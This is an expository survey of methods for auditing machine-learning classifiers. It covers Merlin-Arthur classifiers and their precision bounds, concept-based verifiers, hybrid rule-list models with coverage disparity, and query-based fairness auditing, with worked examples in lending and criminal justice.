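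$$\kappa = \max_{l,\,F}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_{z}\ \frac{P_{-l}(x \text{ contains } z \mid x \in F^*)}{P_{l}(x \text{ contains } z \mid x \in F^*)}\right],$$

where *y* is a random input of class *l* in *F*\* and *z* ranges over the features of *F* that *y* contains. For the fish, the top of the fraction is 1, since the only class 2 image with any fish has all of them. The bottom is 1/6, since each fish is in one of the six class 1 images that have fish. So κ = 6.

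The main theorem covers all the data, and it also drops the assumption that Morgana is perfect. It uses five quantities:

- ε<sub>c</sub> is the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer, in whichever class is worse.
- ε<sub>s</sub> is the share on which Morgana gets a wrong answer, again in the worse class.
- *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.
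- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate. Among inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for some class, it is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name that class wrongly, divided by how often Merlin gets Arthur to name it correctly. The theorem uses the class with the lower ratio.

The bound is

$$\text{Pr}(M) \ \ge\ 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

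A lower bound on precision also gives a lower bound on the information the features carry about the label. If the label has two equally common values, it carries one bit. Features with average precision *p* above a half then carry on average at least 1 − *H*(*p*) bits about it, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose that the regulator measures completeness and soundness of 95% on balanced classes, so that ε<sub>c</sub> = ε<sub>s</sub> = 0.05 and *B* = 1. What this guarantees depends on κ/α:

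| κ/α | Precision is at least | Information about the label, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.34 | No guarantee |

Even the first row is only an average. An average precision of 0.90 guarantees that at least half of the selections have a precision of 0.8 or more, but an individual applicant's selection could have a precision below 0.8.

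### Can anyone find out κ?

In general, nobody can estimate κ from data, because its definition involves every possible set of features. But Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of features in one input. If Merlin shows one of the applicant's thirty facts, κ is therefore at most 30. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.90 then requires a soundness of about 99.83%, assuming a completeness of 95% and an equally strong Morgana. To be 95% confident of that soundness, the regulator would need to see Morgana fail on every one of about 1,800 random applicants from each class, which is feasible. But if Merlin may show any three facts, the limit on κ rises into the thousands, and for arbitrary sets of pixels it is astronomically large.

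A high κ may be hard to exploit, which is one argument for not worrying about it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) considers a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to use features that are as uninformative as possible while keeping completeness and soundness above the required levels. It proves that choosing such features is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

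The proof converts a well-known hard problem into this one. It starts with any graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each line becomes two inputs in the class, which Merlin can certify with either of two features. The honest feature occurs only in those two inputs. The useless feature also occurs in two inputs outside the class, which stand for the ends of the line. If Merlin uses the useless feature, Arthur has to accept it, and Morgana can then use it to fool him on both outside inputs. The soundness requirement limits how many outside inputs the colluders can expose, so they need to find a small set of points with as many lines as possible among them, which is the original hard problem.

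Wäldchen also shows that, under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly *m*<sup>1/8</sup> of the best deception, where *m* is the number of possible features. This limit is fairly weak, since *m*<sup>1/8</sup> is only about 5.6 for a million features, ignoring constants.

He warns that the result doesn't rule out deception. This kind of hardness applies to the worst cases, so a particular dataset can still be easy to exploit, as the fish and fruit are. The argument is most reassuring about codes that arise by accident in training, especially since such a code would also have to work on test data that Merlin and Arthur have never seen. A bank that knows its own data well and can spend months looking for a code is more of a concern.

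### Hiding the reason for a decision

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a provider could discriminate and hide it. Using US census data, they trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier to accept men and reject women, with Merlin allowed to show one fact about each person. They then penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex, and varied both the penalty and the weight on soundness.

| Soundness | Penalty for showing sex | What happened |
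|---|---|---|
| Ignored | None | Merlin showed sex, and the classifier discriminated openly |
| Ignored | 3.5 | Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier discriminated secretly |
| At least 90% | 3.5 | Merlin went back to showing sex |
| At least 90% | 10 | Merlin hid sex, but accuracy fell to 0.45 |

The second row is the boat code again. Everyone in the data has an education and working hours, so Morgana can defeat the code by showing a man's working hours. In the last row the classifier no longer discriminates, since it is about as accurate as guessing, which would be right half the time in this balanced dataset. The provider could not have discrimination, secrecy and soundness all at once. By contrast, when the same researchers trained ordinary networks to hide their use of sex from six post hoc methods, the networks stayed above 98% accuracy.

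This result depends on their having first removed marital status and relationship from the data. When they put these features back, Merlin could hide sex and still reach 71% accuracy with high soundness, mostly by showing the person's relationship to others in the household. Morgana can't stop this, because a woman's file doesn't list her as a husband. The theorem guarantees that the selected features are informative, but it doesn't rule out proxies, since a proxy for sex is also informative about sex.

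An auditor is still better off than with the secret code, because the proxy is visible and the auditor can ask why a lender or employer needs it. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature counts as discrimination. The guarantee also doesn't cover causes. If boats in the test data are nearly always on water but boats elsewhere are not, water will pass the test as evidence of a boat. In such cases, Wäldchen and colleagues can prove only that a selected feature is either informative or misrepresented in the data, so the auditor at least knows where to look.

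### Testing the bound on digits

Wäldchen and colleagues needed features that recur so that they could compare the bound with the true precision. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and trained classifiers to tell 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. One set of pixels that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s. Another set, selected from a 2, appeared in 16 images, all 2s.

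The measured precision was always above the bound, which the paper computed by assuming that κ and α stay close to constant size. The bound was tight when Merlin could show many pixels and much too low when he could show very few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. The paper takes the agreement as evidence that the assumption is correct. This evidence is thin because it comes from two pairs of digits in one of the simplest image collections, and the paper itself calls for more extensive testing.

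In a related experiment on the digits 1 to 5, Merlin and Arthur kept their error rate low without Morgana, even when Merlin could show very few pixels. Those pixels contained little information about the digit, but Merlin and Arthur had learned to use them as a code. With Morgana, the selected pixels were informative, but the error rate rose as their number fell. A regulator that requires soundness should therefore expect some loss of accuracy, at least where the bank may show only a few facts, and shouldn't take a more accurate rival as proof that the sound classifier is badly built.

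### From pixels to concepts

Pixels are poor features for larger images because the number of possible selections is enormous, and a scatter of pixels means little to a person even if it is informative. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same game to concepts instead. A separate, pretrained program first describes the image. For photographs, it scores the image's similarity to each of 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin then picks 32 of these scores, and Arthur decides from them alone. Merlin doesn't receive the label when the system is in use, so completeness here is ordinary accuracy.

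They tested this on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules about their contents) and CLEVR-Hans (computer-generated scenes in three or seven classes). For the CLEVR-Hans scenes they used a different concept program, which describes individual objects. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Ordinary image network: accuracy | Game on pixels: completeness / soundness | Game on concepts: completeness / soundness |
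|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 97.9 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100 |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 98.7 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100 |

Using concepts instead of pixels makes the game practical on photographs, where the pixel version mostly fails. The pixel version's soundness is still above 96% everywhere, so high soundness alone is little evidence that the game works when Arthur may answer "don't know".

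Arthur's own accuracy before Merlin and Morgana were added is a better baseline for the game's effect than ordinary networks, which start from a different pretrained model. When Arthur could use all 10,000 scores, its accuracy was 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet. The game lowered this by about three points on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet. The loss is larger when fewer concepts are shown. With only four, which a person could take in at a glance, completeness in a separate test was 69% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on ImageNet.

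Turan and colleagues also trained Arthur without any pressure from Morgana. Completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. This is probably the paper's most useful result for auditing, because it shows on realistic images that an auditor who measures only accuracy on selected features learns almost nothing about whether an adversary could mislead the classifier with other features.

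The adversary helps less against shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. In CLEVR-Hans, for example, grey cubes may appear in only one class of the training images. Morgana can't expose that shortcut because she has no grey cubes from other classes to show. When all the training images contained such shortcuts, the three-class system scored 94.2% on clean images, slightly below the 95.0% of a comparable concept model trained without the game. When 105 clean images were added to the training data, the system scored 97.1% and the concept model 94.8%.

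### What the concept version can't guarantee

Turan and colleagues don't compute the precision bound for any of these datasets, and describe the theory as motivation, not a certificate. They say κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. Working through the formula suggests that the bound would be vacuous for the large photograph collections even if both were known.

The theorem handles two classes, so it is applied to each class against all the rest. For one ImageNet class out of 1,000, a feature that carries no information has an average precision of 99.8%, because two random images almost always both fall outside that class. The bound can't exceed 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>, and Arthur misses about a third of the images in an average class even with Merlin's help. The guaranteed precision for such a class is therefore at most about 67%, far below the 99.8% of an uninformative feature. CIFAR-100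 has the same problem.

The three-class CLEVR-Hans data are more promising. If every class matched the overall figures and Morgana's true success rate were zero, the bound would be about 0.99, compared with 0.56 for a useless feature when the classes are equally common.

Deciding when two images share a feature is also difficult. A similarity score has many decimal places, so a set of 32 scores will usually match only the image it came from. The measured precision would then be 100% for any selection, including a random one. Turan and colleagues accept that the bound is easiest to evaluate when concepts take a few distinct values, as the bank's yes-or-no facts do.

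Finally, the concepts have to match their names. For pictures of cowboy hats, Merlin's most frequent choices were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots", which make sense. For candles they were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". An auditor who reads "yen" can't tell whether the concept program misidentifies yen or Merlin is using the word for something else. High soundness means that Morgana couldn't mislead Arthur with other selections, but it doesn't ensure that an auditor can understand Merlin's selection.

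### Who plays Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require Merlin-Arthur classifiers with high completeness and soundness for decisions such as hiring. An auditor would use its own Morgana to try to fool the provider's Arthur, then check whether the features that Merlin selects include protected attributes. The auditor wouldn't need to understand how Arthur or Merlin works, but it would need to run Arthur on feature selections it chooses, and the provider would have to use the same Arthur for real decisions.

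The auditor's Morgana must also be about as strong as the provider's Merlin, which is a problem if the auditor is the weaker party. Wäldchen and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show how serious this problem can be. Each image in one class has a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each has a twin in the other class that contains the same pixels hidden among many more. Merlin shows Arthur the few pixels for the first class and an arbitrary set with one more pixel for the second. Arthur can then classify every image correctly by checking the total or counting the pixels.

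The few pixels are useless as evidence because they occur in both classes. To show this, Morgana would have to find, among the many pixels of a twin, a small set that adds up to the fixed total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Merlin never has to solve it, because images in the first class have no other pixels to rule out. The measured soundness could therefore be close to perfect even though α is close to zero and the guarantee is worthless.

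Reusing the provider's Merlin as the adversary doesn't solve this. In one variant of the system, each class has a network trained to make Arthur name that class on any image, and Morgana uses the networks for the wrong classes. Although both players then use the same networks, a network that easily finds the few pixels when they stand alone may fail to find them among many others. This variant was also the least stable in training.

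Real data are probably much easier to work with than the subset-sum example, and the computing power needed so far is modest. Training the concept version on ImageNet takes about five hours on a single graphics processor. The kind of Morgana may matter more than its size. In the digit experiments, a Morgana network became hard to train once Arthur was difficult to fool, and it was slow to react when Arthur developed a new weakness. A search run separately on each image could find such weaknesses immediately. Turan and colleagues used networks for Morgana, and they caution that their soundness figures describe robustness only to those networks. An auditor should run a separate search on each test image before relying on a soundness of 99.99%.

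## Hybrid models that are interpretable on part of their inputs

A bank could let a short list of readable rules decide the straightforward loan applications and send only the rest to its opaque classifier. For every application that a rule decides, the rule is the real reason, so the bank doesn't need an unreliable post hoc explanation. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define such a hybrid by three parts: a region Ω of possible inputs, a simple model *h*<sub>s</sub> that decides the inputs inside the region, and a black box *h*<sub>c</sub> that decides the others:

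$$f(x) = \begin{cases} h_s(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega,\\ h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The hybrid's transparency is the share of inputs that the simple model decides, *C* = P(*x* ∈ Ω). It is 0 for a pure black box and 1 for a fully readable model.

### A rule list that ends in a random forest

Ferry and colleagues trained one such hybrid on the COMPAS data about Florida defendants. It predicts who will reoffend within two years, and it tries its rules in order:

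1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. If the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. If the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use the prediction of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

For a 35-year-old with two prior crimes, the first two rules don't apply and the third does, so the hybrid predicts no reoffending. Anyone with the file can confirm this in seconds without knowing anything about the forest. A 22-year-old with the same record matches none of the rules, so the forest makes the prediction. The reader can confirm that no rule applies, but can't see why the forest predicted what it did.

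On test data, the rules decided 42.7% of cases. The hybrid as a whole was right 68.1% of the time, more often than the forest alone. Every rule requires an age of at least 24, so younger defendants never get a readable decision.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) calls an explanation sufficient if everyone with the same explanation gets the same prediction. A rule that makes the decision is sufficient by construction. It works like an anchor with 100% precision, as long as the bank applies the rules as written.

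### How to find the rules

A good hybrid makes few errors, has few rules and decides many cases with them, and these goals conflict. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, combined them into one score to minimise:

$$\text{error rate} + \theta_1 \times \text{number of rules} - \theta_2 \times \text{transparency}.$$

Wang's hybrid has one set of rules that predict yes and another set that predict no. Inputs that match neither set go to the black box. The search for these rules starts with none and adds or removes one at a time. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse, but less often as the search goes on.

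The search needs the training data and the black box's predictions on them, but no information about how the black box works. Wang and Lin (2019) point out in *Hybrid Predictive Model* that the owner can therefore keep the black box's design confidential. For example, a bank that bought a classifier whose design is secret could still put rules in front of it.

Wang measured how much transparency was free, meaning that it cost no accuracy on test data. The ranges cover three types of black box:

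| Task | Highest free transparency | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 89% to 91% | 3 to 4 |
| Juvenile delinquency | 61% to 82% | 1 to 2 |
| Reoffending after prison | 65% to 82% | 1 to 2 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetics | 10% to 26% | 4 to 5 |

On the juvenile data, accuracy stayed almost flat up to a transparency of about 70% and then dropped quickly. Transparency greatly reduced accuracy in predicting which medical crowdfunding appeals would fail. A neural network using data from each appeal's first week was 96% accurate. Wang restricted the hybrid's rules to facts available at launch, and when they decided 82% of appeals, the hybrid was only 77% accurate.

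Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, train an ordered list that can hand over to the black box after any rule, so that one list gives the user several hybrids to choose from. In their credit example, one rule decides 40% of cases and costs 0.2% in accuracy. Two rules decide 70% for 0.3%, and the full list decides every case for 2.8%. The training maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against transparency, which rewards lists that work well at every stopping point. One of their lists, for the juvenile data, shows why the stopping point matters:

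| Rule | Share of cases it decides | Its accuracy | Black box's accuracy on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The first rule replaces the black box without losing accuracy, while the last is right only slightly more than half the time on cases where the black box is right 71.4% of the time.

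Pan and colleagues also let the user choose between the rule and the black box for each input. They argue that people differ a lot in how much accuracy they would give up for a readable rule, and their survey of 154 people supports this. This freedom is a drawback for a regulator, because if a loan officer can switch to the black box whenever she dislikes the rule's answer, the rule no longer determines the decision. The regulator would have to make the bank set the stopping point in advance.

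Neither of these methods lets the user set the transparency directly. Ferry and colleagues reran both with different random seeds and got very different transparency from the same settings. In half of the runs on COMPAS, a user who wanted a companion list with at least 50% transparency would have had to accept about 75%.

Their own method, HybridCORELS, enforces a minimum transparency as a hard constraint and replaces the random search with an exact one. It extends CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best ordered list from a fixed set of candidate rules. Choosing four rules in order from 300 candidates gives about eight billion possible lists, so the algorithm can't try them all. Instead, it builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score that any extension of each partial list could reach. That score counts the errors the rules have already made, the errors no model could avoid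 because identical records have different outcomes, and the penalty for length. If the score can't beat that of the best list found so far, the algorithm discards the partial list and all its extensions.

HybridCORELS comes in two versions, which train the parts in opposite orders:

- With the black box first, the search knows which training cases the black box gets wrong, so it can choose rules that take over some of those cases.
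- With the rules first, the search assumes that the black box will make only unavoidable errors on the cases the rules leave over. The black box then trains on all the data, but each leftover case counts *e*<sup>α</sup> times as much as a case the rules decide.

At α = 1 a mistake on a leftover case counts about 2.7 times as much as a mistake elsewhere, and at α = 2 about 7.4 times as much. Ferry and colleagues found that moderate specialisation usually helped, by up to 2.27 percentage points on the leftover cases. Too much specialisation could cause overfitting when the rules left few cases over.

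### What an optimality certificate adds

A search that runs to completion proves that no other list it could have built scores better. Ferry and colleagues call this a certificate of optimality. It would help a regulator check a claim by the bank that its rules couldn't cover more than 40% of applicants without losing accuracy. If the bank had used a random search, it might have failed to find better rules only because it was unlucky or didn't search for long. A completed exact search rules out both explanations.

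But the proof covers only the training data and the candidate rules, of which there were at most 300 in these experiments. It also holds only for the given length penalty and, in the black-box-first version, the given black box. In the rules-first version, it covers the whole hybrid only if the black box makes no avoidable errors. A bank that chooses the candidates could leave out the rules it doesn't want anyone to find. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) adds that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of records but not many features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

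This certificate is also hard to check, because the regulator generally has to repeat the search or trust the bank's run to confirm that no better list exists. Repeating the search is feasible, since Ferry and colleagues capped each one at an hour, but the regulator would need the bank's training data and, for the black-box-first version, the black box's predictions on that data.

### Accuracy at a given transparency

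Ferry and colleagues compared the four methods on US census data, where the task is to predict who has a job. For each method they report the hybrid with the highest test accuracy among those with a transparency between 60% and 80%:

| Method | Transparency | Accuracy | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule sets | 64.3% | 72.8% | 2 |
| Companion rule list | 75.8% | 73.7% | 5 |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 70.1% | 74.0% | 6 |
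| HybridCORELS, black box first | 73.0% | 73.7% | 4 |

These figures come from a single split of the data, so they don't reliably distinguish the last three methods. Across all splits, both versions of HybridCORELS kept the black box's accuracy at transparency levels up to about 70%, on this dataset and on an older census dataset about income.

Even a simple method can do well. Schwartz and colleagues grew ordinary decision trees without considering the black box, then handed over any leaf (an endpoint of the tree) where the black box reduced errors enough to justify the loss of transparency. The hybrids' accuracy, averaged over 15 datasets, was 85.4% when the tree had to decide at least a quarter of cases, 85.1% at half and 83.9% at three-quarters. Exact search was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate.

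They also prove that the simple method's error rate is at most 12.5 percentage points above the best possible, if the tree was optimal before any handovers and the black box is equally accurate everywhere. The guarantee becomes useless if the black box's accuracy varies greatly between regions. An auditor who distrusts the bank can't rule that out, because the bank could build a black box that works well for most applicants and badly for a few.

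### The predicted best level of transparency

The COMPAS hybrid beat its own black box, and Ferry and colleagues have a theory of why this can happen. Suppose that some hybrid makes no errors at all and that its region is known. Training on *M* random records then selects a hybrid that makes no errors on those records. If there are |*H*<sub>c</sub>| possible black boxes and |*H*<sub>s</sub>| possible simple models, the probability that the selected hybrid's true error rate exceeds ε is at most

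$$(1-|H_c|)\,C^M + (1-|H_s|)(1-C)^M + |H_c|\bigl((1-C)e^{-\varepsilon}+C\bigr)^M + |H_s|\bigl(Ce^{-\varepsilon}+1-C\bigr)^M.$$

For small ε, many records and a transparency not too close to 0 or 1, this is approximately

$$|H_c|\,e^{-\varepsilon(1-C)M} + |H_s|\,e^{-\varepsilon C M}.$$

About (1 − *C*)*M* of the training records fall outside the region. If the rules decide nearly everything, too few records are left to expose a bad black box that looks perfect by luck. If the rules decide almost nothing, the same problem affects the simple model. The bound is therefore lowest somewhere in between, which Ferry and colleagues call a sweet spot. Setting the derivative of the approximation to zero puts it at

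$$C \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ln\left(|H_c|/|H_s|\right)}{2\varepsilon M}.$$

The best transparency thus rises with the amount of data and falls as the black box becomes more complex relative to the rules. Ferry and colleagues found the same two trends when they averaged the bound over all values of ε.

Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that the transparency that minimizes it needn't be the best in practice. Indeed, the minimizing transparency is never above one half, however good the rules are. The bound can also be far too large to be useful. In their example the simple models are small decision trees on 200 yes-or-no features, of which there are about 3 × 10¹⁸. With a thousand times as many black boxes, 1,000 records and ε = 0.05, the bound on the probability is over a billion even at the best transparency. With 10,000 records it becomes tiny, but the theorem also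 assumes that a perfect hybrid exists. The COMPAS hybrid is wrong about 32% of the time, so the theorem can't explain its success. Ferry and colleagues recommend trying several levels of transparency and measuring the results.

### What survives an adversarial black box

Suppose the bank's rules decide 70% of applications and are wrong on 10% of those, and that the regulator knows nothing about the black box. The rules' errors make up 7% of all applications. The black box decides the other 30% and could get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the overall error rate is between 7% and 37%. In general, if the rules' error rate is *e*<sub>s</sub>,

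$$C e_s \;\le\; \text{overall error} \;\le\; C e_s + (1-C).$$

This follows from the definition, not from an experiment. It holds whatever the black box does, even if its owner designed it to deceive or replaces it after the audit, as long as the bank follows the rules and the applicants stay similar. The regulator still has to measure the rules' error rate, even though refused applicants have no repayment records.

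The range of possible overall error rates is as wide as the share of cases left to the black box. For the first rule in the juvenile list, which decides 83.7% of cases with 6.7% error, the overall error rate would be between 5.6% and 21.9%. A regulator that wanted to guarantee an overall error rate below 20% from rules with 10% error would need the rules to decide at least 89% of cases. It could narrow the range by sampling the black box's answers, but only if those answers were genuine.

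Partial coverage gives a weak guarantee on the demographic parity gap. Suppose the rules decide 70% of each group and approve 42% of all applicants in each group. The black box decides the other 30% and could approve all or none of them, so either group's overall approval rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and the gap could be as large as 0.30. Even when the rules approve equal shares of both groups, they would have to decide at least 95% of each group to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

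The guarantees are stronger for individual applicants. If a rule refuses someone for an income below $20,000 and two missed payments, that is the true reason. Without access to the black box, an examiner can check that reason against the applicant's file and run all of last year's applications through the rules. If even one applicant covered by the rules got a different decision, that proves the bank didn't follow the rules.

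### What the provider gains by choosing the cases

The bank still chooses which applicants the rules cover. It could write rules for the cases nobody would dispute and leave the contested ones to the black box. It would then report high transparency and a low error rate for its rules, while the applicants most likely to complain would get no readable explanation.

It could also cover one group less than the other. Suppose the rules approve 60% of the applicants they cover in each group, and the black box approves 60% of the remaining applicants in group A but refuses all of them in group B. With two groups of 5,000, the result depends on how the bank spreads the same 70% transparency:

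| | Even coverage | Uneven coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A that the rules decide | 70% | 90% |
| Share of group B that the rules decide | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate in group A | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate in group B | 42% | 30% |
| Parity gap | 0.18 | 0.30 |

An auditor who looked only at the rules and the overall transparency would see no difference between the groups in either column. The auditor should therefore ask for the model's transparency on each group.

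### Unequal coverage in practice

Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how unevenly hybrids cover different groups when nobody is trying to make them uneven. They define interpretability coverage disparity as the highest share of any group that the rules decide, minus the lowest:

$$\text{ICD} = \max_p \frac{|\Omega \cap S_p|}{|S_p|} - \min_p \frac{|\Omega \cap S_p|}{|S_p|},$$

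where *S*<sub>p</sub> is the set of people in group *p*. In the example above it is 0 with even coverage and 0.4 with uneven coverage. The auditor needs only the rules and people's data to calculate it, so an adversarial black box can't distort it.

A second measure, interpretability coverage arbitrariness, concerns individuals. Many hybrids can be about equally accurate and still send different people to the black box. If the rules decide person *x* in a share *q* of these hybrids, then

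$$\text{ICA}(x) = 1 - 2\left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

It is 0 if the rules decide a person's case in all of the hybrids or in none of them, and 1 if they decide it in exactly half.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested hybrid rule sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on COMPAS and the two census datasets. They compared groups by age, gender and race. For each setting of each method, they trained one hybrid on the original training data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it, then kept those with nearly the best accuracy.

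Disparities were large in almost every setting, and some came close to 1.0, meaning that the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. Hybrid rule sets on COMPAS generally covered African-American defendants less than other defendants. The causes are unclear and probably vary between datasets, but rules that use age, as in the COMPAS list, can exclude a whole age group.

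The disparities were usually largest at a transparency of 25% to 75%. This is partly because high transparency limits how unequal the coverage can be, at least between large groups. With two groups of equal size and a transparency of 95%, for example, the disparity can't exceed 0.10, because even if everyone left to the black box belongs to one group, the rules still decide 90% of that group's cases.

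Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list with a disparity above 0.05 on the training data. The disparity on test data fell substantially, while accuracy hardly changed and the lists grew only slightly. Predictions often became more equal too. In one test on COMPAS, tightening the limit for gender from 0.25 to 0.05 cut the average parity gap from about 0.22 to about 0.16 among the most transparent hybrids trained with the black box first. However, these tests involved no dishonest provider, and a bank with even coverage can still discriminate through its black box, as the first column of the approval table shows.

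More coverage may not always be better for a group. The rules give people a reason they can check, but the last rule in the juvenile list was 19 points less accurate than the black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues say user studies are needed to determine whether more coverage helps people understand decisions.

Limiting disparity did not reduce arbitrariness, which was also highest at intermediate levels of transparency. An applicant might get a readable reason this year and go to the black box after the bank retrains, even though her file is unchanged and the new hybrid is no more accurate. Jabbar Zare and colleagues consider this hard to fix during training, because arbitrariness is a property of a whole set of models and the bank trains only one at a time.

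## Auditing a model by querying it

A regulator can check whether the bank's classifier treats two groups differently without relying on explanations of its decisions. It can submit applications from each group and compare the approval rates. The number of applications it needs depends on how precise an estimate it wants and what it already knows about the classifier. This method assumes that the bank gives the regulator the same answers it gives its customers.

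### Sample sizes for honest answers

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true one. If *p* is a group's true approval rate and *p̂* is the rate among *n* random applicants from that group, then

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

To know the gap to within 0.05, it is enough to know each group's rate to within 0.025. To be 95% confident of both, the regulator can allow each a 2.5% chance of failure. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 gives

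$$n = \frac{\ln 80}{2 \times 0.025^2} \approx 3{,}506$$

applicants per group, or about 7,000 altogether.

This number is conservative. Applying the same inequality directly to the difference between the two rates lowers it to 1,476 per group, and the usual normal approximation lowers it to about 750. None of these numbers depends on how complicated the classifier is. To estimate the gap to within 0.01 instead of 0.05, the regulator needs 25 times as many applicants, or about 87,600 per group by the conservative method.

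Random sampling doesn't use what the regulator knows about the model. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose income is above some threshold between $0 and $100,000. The regulator can submit an income of $50,000, then $25,000 or $75,000 depending on the answer, and find the threshold to the nearest dollar in 17 queries. It can then calculate the gap from its own list of applicants' incomes. Choosing each query based on earlier answers is called active learning.

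*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) applies this idea to parity gaps. An auditor who has learned a good copy of a classifier can also estimate the classifier's gap fairly well. If the copy and the original disagree on a share α of applicants, their gaps differ by at most α divided by the smaller group's share of the population. With two equal groups, a copy that agrees with the original on 97.5% of applicants gives the gap to within 0.05.

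The saving can be large for linear classifiers, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of *d* features is above a threshold. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution in each group, rescaled so that the average applicant is at zero. The approval rate then depends only on which side of the boundary the average applicant is on, and how far away the boundary is. The auditor starts at the average applicant, changes one feature at a time, and uses a binary search to find the value *m*ᵢ at which the decision flips. The distance to the boundary is

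$$r = \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i^{-2}\Bigr)^{-1/2}.$$

With 20 features, Yan and Zhang's procedure takes about 540 queries per group to find the gap to within 0.05, and about 620 to find it to within 0.01. The extra precision takes few additional queries because each step of a binary search halves the remaining error.

An auditor can't expect to save this many queries on every model. Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound that depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If *d* is at least 1,600, then for some populations and models every method needs on the order of min(*d*, 1/ε²) queries to reliably estimate the gap to within ε. When *d* is very large, random sampling is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case, even if the provider is honest.

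### Fewer queries with explanations

A regulator may want to know whether the classifier uses a particular feature at all, such as the applicant's postcode. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied whether explanations reduce the number of queries needed to find out. They consider pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, and call a pair responsive if the model classifies the two inputs differently. The auditor must always answer no if there are no responsive pairs. If more than a fraction ε of all pairs are responsive, it must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ.

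Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs until it finds a responsive one, which takes on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs. It needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of catching a feature that matters in 1% of pairs. This works for any type of model.

An auditor can tell whether a linear classifier uses a feature from a single query if the provider also returns the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. The auditor checks whether the feature differs between the two inputs. This works because the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the differences between the inputs are proportional to the classifier's weights. Suppose a refused applicant's nearest approved counterpart has $4,000 more income, $2,000 more savings and the same number of years at her address. Income then has twice the weight of savings, and years at the address has no weight.

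This argument holds only for features that can vary continuously. With yes-or-no facts like the bank's, the nearest counterpart differs in as few facts as possible, so a fact that stays the same may still have a large weight.

Anchors help less in the worst case. An anchor here is a box around the input in which every decision is the same. The auditor tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far, approximates this set with an ellipsoid, and chooses the next query along the ellipsoid's longest axis. Yadav and colleagues add anchor augmentation, in which the auditor draws extra points from the anchor and treats them as labelled without querying them.

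The worst case is an anchor whose points all lie on a ray from the origin through the queried input. If the boundary passes through the origin, every point on the ray gets the same decision as the input, so the anchor adds no information. The auditor then needs on the order of *d* ln(1/ε) queries, as it would without explanations. Typical anchors are more useful. On the US census data, an auditor using them learned the weights more accurately than one without them, with less than half as many queries.

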